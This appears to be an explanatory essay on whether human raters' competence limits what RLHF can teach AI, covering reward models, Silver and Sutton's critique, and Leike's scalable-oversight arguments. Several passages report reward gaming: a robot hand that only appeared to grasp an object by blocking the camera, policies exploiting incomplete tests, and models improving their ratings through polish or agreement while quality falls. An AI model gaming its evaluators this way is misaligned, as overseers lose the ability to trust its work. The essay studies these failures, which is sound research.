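# Whether human judges' competence limits what AI can learn from human ratings

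## How human ratings become a training signal, and what a ceiling would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their outputs. People compare outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model on those choices to predict which output a person would pick, and adjust the first system until its outputs score well on that prediction. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron among the language models trained with it since.

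Because the signal comes from people, it may reflect the limits of their competence. A rater who cannot write a good proof, and perhaps cannot follow one, still has to judge which of two proofs is better, and the system learns from that judgment. Researchers disagree on whether this keeps the system near the rater's own level, as training it to imitate the rater's work might.

Judges, or raters, are the people who compare or score outputs. The policy is the system being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that turns a situation (here, usually a written prompt) into an output. The reward model predicts the judges' preferences.

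### From a comparison to a reward

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Their judges, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long. For each pair they picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. An agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of play to learn a game, far more than anyone could pay people to watch, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to score everything else. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

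Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same loop to a language model that summarised Reddit posts. They started with a policy trained to copy human-written summaries. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the human originals, and asked judges to pick the better of two. They published 64,832 of these comparisons. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had judges rank four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking saves effort because one ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and one of nine gives thirty-six.

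To turn choices into numbers, all this work uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score, r, and ties the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores one summary at 3 and another at 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that judges will choose the first summary with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

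To fit the reward model, developers start from the judges' choices and look for scores that make those choices probable. The usual loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first summary and 1.31 if the judge chose the second, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

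A gap in reward therefore reflects how reliably judges pick one output over another, which can differ a good deal from how much better that output is. The gap is large for a trivial improvement that every judge notices and zero for a major one that no judge can see. Lambert also points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the label marks only the less bad one.

### Training the policy, and keeping it near its start

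With a reward model in hand, the developers let the policy answer a large number of prompts, score each answer, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more probable. They also subtract a penalty for drift. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the full reward for an output is

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the policy now gives to the output, p_start is the probability that the starting policy gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an output that training has made ten times likelier loses about 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

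The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to those the developers used to fit the reward model. The model's scores become unreliable on outputs far from those examples, and a policy can keep gaining reward while its work gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The penalty also makes a ceiling harder to identify, since a policy may stop improving because β holds it back, at a point where the judges could still have told better work from worse.

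A simpler way to use the same scores is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second. The policy does not change, so researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for judging full training. The gain comes from selecting among outputs of varying quality. The policy produces the outputs, some better than its average, and the judge or reward model only chooses among them, so it does not have to produce the winning answer itself.

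The last step is to collect new comparisons from the judges, because the policy changes during training and produces things that the early comparisons never covered. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this step by gathering all their comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the game, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

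By 2026, RLHF was one stage of a longer training process. Lambert divides the training that follows a language model's initial training on text into three methods: imitation of good answers, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem. He credits preference training mainly with style and with a smaller gain in capability. So when a current model does mathematics that its raters could not, that alone is weak evidence about what AI can learn from human ratings, because much of the skill may have come from training on checked answers.

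### Why copying is thought to stop near human level

In imitation, by contrast, developers collect answers that people have written and adjust the policy to make those answers more probable, one fragment of text at a time. The policy scores best on this measure when it produces each kind of answer as often as the human writers do. A policy that wrote consistently better would score worse, because it would give too little probability to their ordinary work and their mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues complained in 2020 that such training rewards a model for reproducing poor demonstrations along with good ones, and that it treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error.

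Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods that infer a reward from human demonstrations face a similar limit, since they struggle to outperform the demonstrator. By contrast, people who give feedback on the system's own behaviour do not need to be able to perform near the best level themselves.

The limit has known exceptions. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes a method that learned Atari games from poor demonstrations and outperformed them, without access to the games' real scores. The method used a ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better to infer a reward, which it could then pursue past the best example. A sequel, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produced the ranking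 automatically, with no human labels. These exceptions fit the general account fairly well, because a ranking gives a learner a direction in which to improve, which copying alone does not.

A comparison is such an ordering, and it contains no sample of the judge's own work. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for what the judge could have written. One of the aims Christiano and colleagues listed was to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want without being able to demonstrate it. Their best-known case is a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Few people could have steered its joints through a backflip by hand. But a backflip is very easy to recognise, and the harder cases are those where people may not be able to recognise the behaviour they want.

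### Two claims that share a word

The claim that human ratings impose a ceiling can mean either that a model trained on ratings cannot do better than its judges could do themselves (a skill ceiling), or that it stops improving once its judges no longer prefer the better output (a judgement ceiling).

Suppose a diner who cannot cook tastes two versions of a soup every evening and says which he likes more. The cook keeps the winner and varies it the next day. After a few months the soup is far better than anything the diner could make, so his inability to cook did not impose a skill ceiling. The process reaches a judgement ceiling when the two bowls differ only in ways that a trained palate would catch and his does not. His choices are then random, and the cook can learn nothing more from them.

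When the diner chooses by coin toss, his choices split evenly, so the formula gives a reward gap of zero and the policy has no direction to move in. If he had a fixed bias toward salt, his choices would be consistent, the gap would be nonzero, and the policy would learn to make saltier soup. Whether a judge's errors are random or lean in one direction therefore makes a large difference to what a policy learns from them.

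An argument against one ceiling often doesn't count against the other. The backflip is evidence against a skill ceiling, but it has almost no bearing on the point at which raters can no longer judge reliably. Evidence that raters miss errors in long computer programs would support a judgement ceiling, though that ceiling might still be well above those raters' own programming ability.

The judgement ceiling also depends on what the judge sees, for how long, and with what help, so it isn't fixed for each person. Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned from human comparisons to beat the first level of the Atari game Q*bert. They suspected this was because the clips, which lasted a second or two, were confusing and hard to evaluate. The same contractors might have judged better with ten-second clips.

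### Why the judges cannot find their own ceiling

Win rates from the same judges who trained a system can't show whether the judges' competence has limited what it learned. When these judges see no improvement, either the system has stalled or they can no longer tell the difference. They may also report steady progress when the system is only giving them more of something they like. Finding a ceiling therefore requires an independent measure of quality, such as a hidden set of tests, a known answer, or what happens later when somebody relies on the output.

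Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier summarization project, labelers rated the trained model's summaries highly while researchers thought them fairly poor. For their own project, they therefore trained labelers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that both groups applied the same standard, but it cannot reveal errors that both missed. A ceiling in the researchers' judgement could not have shown up, because the team had defined its goal as summaries that were as good as possible by that judgement.

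Games allow a cleaner test. Christiano and colleagues hid the real score from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent played. To compare human judgement with perfect judgement, they also trained agents on comparisons from a synthetic judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher real score. On most of the seven Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the real score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score counts only success. On Q*bert, the synthetic judge's comparisons eventually brought the agent close to the level reached by training on the real score, but human comparisons did not. Each result with human judges comes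 from a single run, so the differences between games may partly reflect chance. Testing the skill ceiling as well would require the contractors' own scores at the games.

Some outputs have no outside measure of quality, even in principle. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. One poem may be better only in the sense that people like it more, and in that case a judgement ceiling has little meaning. Where an outside measure does exist, developers can often train on it directly and need raters less. Experiments on the ceiling therefore tend to use tasks with a known answer and hide that answer from the judges. Applying the results to work that nobody can check requires a further inference.

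## The view that human judges set a ceiling

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the best-known case that ratings impose a limit. Silver was a central figure in building AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object mainly to when people give their ratings. An expert judges a health agent's advice, or an experiment that a scientific agent suggests, before anyone has followed the advice or run the experiment. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they write that relying on it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates.

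The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward for an action is a judge's opinion of it, formed before anyone has seen what the action leads to.
2. Training makes highly rated actions more probable and poorly rated ones less probable, and the agent gets no other evidence about which actions are good.
3. Some of the best actions look worse to experts, beforehand, than inferior ones do.
4. Training therefore steers the agent away from those actions, and its performance stops at the best of what experts can appreciate in advance.

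The first two steps describe a procedure, and few people would dispute them. Whether human judges "usually" set a ceiling depends on the empirical claim that experts undervalue some of the best actions. In a field where experts seldom misjudge a proposal, the ceiling might be so high that no agent would come near it. Silver and Sutton don't estimate how often experts rank actions in the wrong order.

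Later in the same essay they drop the qualifier and write that, under human-centred training, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The argument about prejudgement doesn't support this much stronger claim, because a judge can recognise a good idea that is new to everyone, including the judge.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from systems that learned without ratings. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which accepts any valid proof, however odd it looks. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that learning from checked results works, but weaker evidence about ratings, because the essay has no comparable experiment in which mathematicians scored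 AlphaProof's attempts by eye.

Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of an earlier age. A thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. Their example is about copying experts, but it also applies to learning from ratings. A panel of physicists in 1726 would presumably have marked down an answer that used quantum mechanics, unless someone showed them the experiments.

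### Move 37

The standard example is AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that all the experts commenting were sure it was a mistake. It later proved key to AlphaGo's victory. Kahn suggests that human evaluators might have given the move a thumbs-down if they had rated it the way they rate a chatbot's answers. He was writing ten years after the match, so his account may slightly overstate the commentators' certainty.

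AlphaGo, by contrast, chose the move because it estimated that the move gave it a better chance of winning than the alternatives. It had learned to make such estimates partly by playing games against itself to the end. Professionals also learn from results, but from far fewer games, most of which don't include such a move.

Suppose developers had instead trained a Go program on professionals' opinions, and nine in ten judges preferred a conventional move to move 37. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that split into a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, against move 37. If training penalizes drift from the starting policy, with β as the penalty's weight, the best policy multiplies each move's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 1, the odds of playing move 37 instead of the conventional move fall by a factor of nine. With β at 0.1, they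 fall by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion. The program would in effect never play move 37 again, so the judges would not see it in later comparisons and could not correct themselves.

Expert ratings mislead the program when the experts share a mistaken opinion. An even split would have left its odds of playing the move unchanged. Rewarding the program for winning avoids this problem, but learning is slow because one win gives very little information about any single move. The program has to play similar moves in many games before the good ones stand out.

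A single famous move doesn't show how common such cases are. Kahn adds that chess players have often called the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, "alien", and that its counterintuitive moves often prove brilliant, so move 37 was probably not an isolated case. But in Go and chess, the value of a move may emerge only dozens of moves later, whereas a judge can see most of the merits of a Reddit post summary by reading it.

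### Tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the agent's environment after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and an agent designing a strong material could learn from the material's simulated tensile strength.

People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, and someone who has exercised can report how tired they are. Silver and Sutton expect AI to help people more by learning from such reports than from an expert's advance assessment of the recipe or exercise programme. On their account, the objection to human ratings applies only to those made before the outcome is known.

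This concession narrows the claim a great deal. A spectator who knew only how to read the result of a Go game could have rewarded AlphaGo correctly, while professionals judging the game in progress could not. Timing also affects what a rating measures. A traveller who gives an itinerary a thumbs-up on first reading is prejudging it, but the same thumbs-up after the trip reports a consequence. Silver and Sutton even include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption.

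Much of what raters do in RLHF falls between judging a plan and judging its result. Someone who reads two summaries and finds one clearer has already experienced part of what a summary is for, but may never find out whether it misled them about the original. The gap between proposal and outcome is wider for research ideas, and experts' scores can change once somebody has carried an idea out.

The cake is also an unusually favourable example, because the person who eats it can hardly be wrong about whether he enjoyed it. Pain relief is harder to judge, because a rating given after an outcome is only as good as the part of the outcome that the rater has seen. A patient can say that a pill stopped his headache, but he cannot feel the harm it may do to his kidneys over ten years.

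Some outcomes take a long time to measure. Silver and Sutton propose that an agent trying to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide measurements, but those arrive slowly and also reflect everything else people do to the atmosphere. They accept that new drugs still need lengthy trials, and they say such delays might slow AI's self-improvement. The delays are also one reason developers will keep asking experts for their opinions in advance.

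Someone must also choose which consequences count. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would select and combine grounded signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mix according to how satisfied the user later was. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

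This approach still depends on human judgement, but at a higher level. If a learner of Spanish is pleased with his rising exam marks and doesn't notice that he still can't hold a conversation, his feedback won't lead the system to change its target. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment (an AI system pursuing what people actually want) is not guaranteed. One reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts their forecast that powerful AI will learn by reinforcement and will in many ways resemble DeepMind's game-playing programs more than today's language models. It strongly rejects their suggestion that they know, in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

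### From underrated to undiscoverable

Even when judges rate in advance, the agent may still learn a strategy that they undervalue. Suppose strategy A deserves ten points and strategy B deserves six. Judges who give A seven and B six badly undervalue A but still prefer it, and a policy trained on their comparisons will learn to use it. The undervaluation does harm only when it reverses the order, for example if the judges give A five and B six.

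An agent may also reach a strange strategy through small changes, each of which the judges like, even if they would have rejected the full strategy if they had seen it all at once. But such a path may not exist. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, had no intermediate version, because a Go stone has to be placed on a single point.

A policy can fail to learn a strategy in two ways. It may produce the strategy once and then lose it because the judges marked it down, or it may never produce the strategy at all. In the second case a grounded reward doesn't help either, because a program that learns from wins must try a move before it can learn that the move wins. If a policy would play a brilliant move once in 10,000 attempts, its developers need a way to generate a great many attempts and a reliable way to score them. Games that run quickly and take little compute provide both, so some of AlphaGo's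 advantage over a system that learns from ratings may come from the number of attempts it could make.

Judges' standards can also change. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero's new strategies for chess and Go changed how people play these games. A panel of professionals would presumably rate a move like AlphaGo's higher now than in 2016, but somebody had to play the move and win first. The ceiling rises as fast as judges learn about outcomes, which may be very slow in a field where outcomes take decades.

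With these corrections, the argument supports a judgement ceiling. If judges consistently rank a better action below a worse one, and neither they nor the policy ever gets feedback from outcomes, training the policy hard on their ratings will move it away from the better action. But "impenetrable" is too strong a word for this ceiling, because it rises when the judges learn something.

The argument doesn't support a skill ceiling, because none of its steps depends on whether judges could do the task themselves. It is compatible with the simulated robot's backflip, since the judges watched the robot land. Skill at the task doesn't always prevent misjudgment either, as the commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake were experts at Go.

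### Who holds the view now

Silver has since built a company on a broader version of the idea. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), he contrasted AlphaZero with language models, which depend on human data and feedback. That September he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving a machine what people already know does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World, 2025). By November, the abstract of his Cambridge talk *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025) described the move away from human data as "inevitable".

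He left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. A person familiar with Silver's thinking told Kahn that the company aims to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sequoia Capital, one of its backers, describes the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also backed the company, says its purpose is to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

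That programme goes well beyond what the argument about prejudgement supports. AlphaProof started from human proofs and surpassed them, so a developer could accept everything Silver and Sutton say about ratings and still train models on human text. The size of the investment reflects investors' confidence in Silver, not how often experts undervalue good ideas.

Sutton still holds this view. "You try things, you see what works. No one has to tell you," he said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports that he told the WAIC conference in China in July 2026 that learning from human data, including fine-tuning by experts, had reached its limit. He also said there that language models lack goals and a reward signal. Taken literally, this overlooks RLHF, which gives a model a reward, but Sutton evidently thinks that reward is too detached from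 the world to count. He has co-founded Oak Lab, whose agents are meant to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* puts it.

Other prominent sceptics about current language models often have different reasons. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* groups Silver with Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. Tworek objects that models stop learning once their training ends, which would be a problem even if every rating were perfect. The same article reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to make substantial progress.

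In their August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues take up Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" but put more weight on the quantity of human judgement than on its timing. They argue that people cannot keep pace with the length and complexity of what models now produce, and that judges may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. They are also more cautious than Silver and Sutton about rewards from an environment, which may still depend on references, rules and surroundings that people made. For example, if the people who wrote a program's tests forgot to check for a bug, a policy that produces the bug gets full reward.

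## The view that judging is easier than producing

People can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 method for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior". One of them, Jan Leike, later stated the general principle that "Evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay he wrote while at OpenAI. If he is right, ratings can train a model to do work well beyond its raters' own abilities.

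### Searching and selecting

Producing good work requires finding it among a vast number of possible outputs. In RLHF the policy searches, and the judge only says which of two results is better. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explain the benefit in terms of credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a good result. Someone demonstrating a task has to solve that problem, because every action must be roughly right, while someone judging results can leave it to the learning algorithm. For example, a judge can see that a robot has landed on its feet without knowing which joint it needed to bend, or when.

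A small calculation shows how the gains add up. Suppose the policy makes two attempts, scattered around its current level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and training then moves its level to whichever attempt the judge prefers. With a perfect judge the policy gains 0.56 units per round on average, because the better of two such attempts lies that far above the mean. With a judge who picks the better attempt with probability p, the average gain is

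(2p − 1) × 0.56

When p is 0.7, the gain is about 0.23 units per round, so a hundred rounds improve the policy by about 23 units. The formula doesn't include the judge's own ability at the task. Careless mistakes also do little harm here. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their judges answered at random 10% of the time, which would lower an otherwise perfect judge's p to 0.95 and reduce the gain by a tenth.

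The calculation assumes that p, the judge's accuracy, stays at 70% however good the work becomes, and that the policy's attempts keep varying as widely as they did at first. If p falls to 0.5, progress stops, and below 0.5 each round makes the work worse. Much of the disagreement about ceilings is therefore about how p changes as the policy improves.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The backflip was one of three behaviours that Christiano and colleagues taught without any existing reward. They also trained a simulated two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, they taught an agent playing the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars, although the game's score rewards overtaking them. The agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted its driving.

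According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person spent less than an hour judging its backflips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip than the person's judgments did. Recognising the behaviour was therefore easier than performing it or describing it in code.

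For these three results, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and then assessed the behaviour by watching it. Anyone can check a backflip this way, but the results are weak evidence about work that looks right and isn't.

The tasks with hidden scores are a stricter test, and contractors did most of the judging on them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were usually as useful as 350 to 700 from the synthetic judge. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the human comparisons worked significantly better than the synthetic judge's. The researchers had told the human judges to put standing upright first and speed second, and they think this gave the robot a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

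The judges' credit for partial progress on Enduro helped in a similar way. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so at first it learns almost nothing from the score. The agent learned more from the judges' opinions of its progress than from the score itself, which is a counterexample to the view that rewards based on measured consequences are always better.

But the advantage may have been only in how quickly the agent learned, not in how well it could eventually play. Christiano and colleagues note that their Enduro results were comparable to those of DQN, an earlier algorithm that learned from the game's score. On the robotics tasks, even agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from the synthetic judge did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. A reward model can apparently smooth out a signal even when its judges add no human insight.

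Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the AI's performance on Enduro as superhuman. The contractors who judged the Atari games had instructions to play for five minutes before they began, so they probably weren't experts. Of the experiments' results, this one came closest to showing directly that an AI can surpass its judges' skill, though the post gives no human score for comparison.

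Leike, Martic and Legg also report that the method failed completely on Q\*bert and Breakout, probably for different reasons. The agent eventually succeeded with synthetic comparisons on Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. This suggests that the problem lay with the human judges and the confusing clips they were shown. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, better judges would not have been enough, because even perfect comparisons never brought the agent to the level it reached by training on the score.

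The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judges no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on. In the Atari games, the researchers found that longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

OpenAI acknowledges in its post that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the same judges estimate depth and judge the task correctly.

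### How far the principle reaches

Leike and Krueger assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour, fewer insights or less computation. They allow for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may take as much work as giving one, but suggest that asking for an explanation makes judging easier again.

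This version is close to Silver and Sutton's view because it refers to "outcomes". The paper cites AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of the creativity that its authors want from machine learning. But a judge who rates such a move before the game is over has to do the credit assignment that the method was supposed to spare him. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) say in *AI safety via debate* that nobody can assess a move by AlphaZero without being roughly as strong a player, although a novice can count the score at the end.

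By 2022 Leike was defending a broader claim that covered work people judge by reading it. His essay uses everyday examples as evidence. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and Leike argues that if these assessments were uninformative, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

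In most of these cases the judge has outside evidence, such as the spectator's scoreboard or the phone the shopper can hold. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without laboratory equipment, and he says the market is often full of poor products as a result.

Academic reviewing is closer to what raters do. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about twelve hours in total. Yet when the conference had separate committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike calls this agreement "incredibly high", given the difference in effort.

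I would put less weight on it than he does.

If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is better than chance but some way short of reliable. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision. The reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves, so their record is little evidence of how well judges weaker than the author would do.

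Judging can also be easier than producing and still be too hard for human raters. A reviewer may spot a bad paper in an hour but be unable to tell a good one from a great one, and improving a policy that already writes good papers requires that finer distinction.

### Checking a solution and finding one

Leike and Irving support the principle with an analogy from computer science. An example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits each city exactly once on a map of twenty cities with roads between some of them. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible orders. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the time that known algorithms need can still grow exponentially with the number of cities. Checking a proposed route takes only twenty steps.

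P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that people can only judge. They write the second case as

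∃x. H(q, x)

which means that there is some answer x to the question q that the judge H accepts. The policy looks for x, and the judge only has to evaluate H. A judge with little computing power can therefore supervise a solver with a great deal more, so no general law ties the solver to the judge's level.

Judging is even easier when it only requires a comparison. It may be very hard to confirm that a route is the shortest possible, but it is easy to add up the lengths of two routes and pick the shorter one. Similarly, a rater in RLHF only has to pick the better of two answers and doesn't need to recognise the best possible answer.

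The analogy doesn't show that people are good judges, however. In the mathematical version, H never makes a mistake, and even a small error rate can matter a great deal when the search is long. Suppose one output in a million is right, and the judge always accepts it but also accepts one wrong output in 10,000. Out of a million outputs, the judge accepts about 101, and about 100 of those are wrong. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and leave the question of how human judges perform to experiments.

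Some tasks are harder to judge than to do. Leike points out that writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. He thinks the same may be true of code that a reviewer suspects is malicious and so can't safely run. Rewriting the program from scratch could take less work than finding a well-hidden flaw.

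### What its defenders concede, and what they defend now

In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed tasks that people could not judge unaided, including machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects take time to appear. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* graphs the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which rises as AI improves, and the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays the same. He expects RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross. He proposes raising this ceiling on human judgement by giving judges AI assistance.

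Leike was more pessimistic about unaided ratings in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He said that people could still usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good, but that experiments in which small models supervised larger ones had given him "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale". He added that this was an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

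Some still defend the principle in 2026, mostly in versions where the judge gets help or has less to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) starts from the idea that a judge need "only adjudicate between competing solutions" from two AI debaters, and proves results about how little of the debate an idealised judge has to read.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated his position that January in *Alignment is not solved*. He is more optimistic about alignment than before, but he says researchers are still doing it "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, but made little progress. Their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks they have labels for.

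His plan therefore requires experts to judge work near their own level. This is a much weaker requirement than judging work far above it, which the principle was once expected to make possible. He wants to build an AI researcher about as good as the people on his team and leave the alignment of far more capable systems to it. His team could follow its work because it would be in their own field.

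A commenter on the post doubts that anyone could find and check all the small judgements that research involves, such as how to structure a program or which results to plot. Leike accepts that research taste may be hard to evaluate. If so, he suggests letting the models try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, and then having them replicate the most interesting findings several times. That would shift some of the judging from proposals to results, much as Silver and Sutton recommend.

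## The view that pushing past the judge makes a model worse

Leike expects RLHF to start failing once AI takes on tasks that people can no longer judge. Training past that point continues to reinforce whatever still earns higher ratings, such as length, confidence, polish or agreement with the user. If those come at the expense of quality, the model gets worse while its ratings rise.

### A plateau or a decline

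In the earlier calculation with two attempts per round, the policy plateaus if the judge guesses, and declines by about 0.11 units per round if the judge picks the better attempt only 40% of the time. A judge does worse than guessing only if worse outputs look better with some regularity.

Pushing past the judge can make a model worse when visible and hidden qualities compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a system whose goal includes only some of the things its owner cares about. In their example, the owner of a recommendation feed values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The owner's utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure.

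Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and that no score can go below zero. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It ends near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The part the designers measure rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the owner ends up worse off than at the start.

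Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually does unlimited harm if the omitted qualities can fall far enough and no amount of the other qualities can make up for the loss. A judge who can't see some quality leaves it out of the ratings in much the same way. But if the policy can polish a proof without making it less sound, the judge's taste for polish does no damage.

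### Errors that more care would prevent

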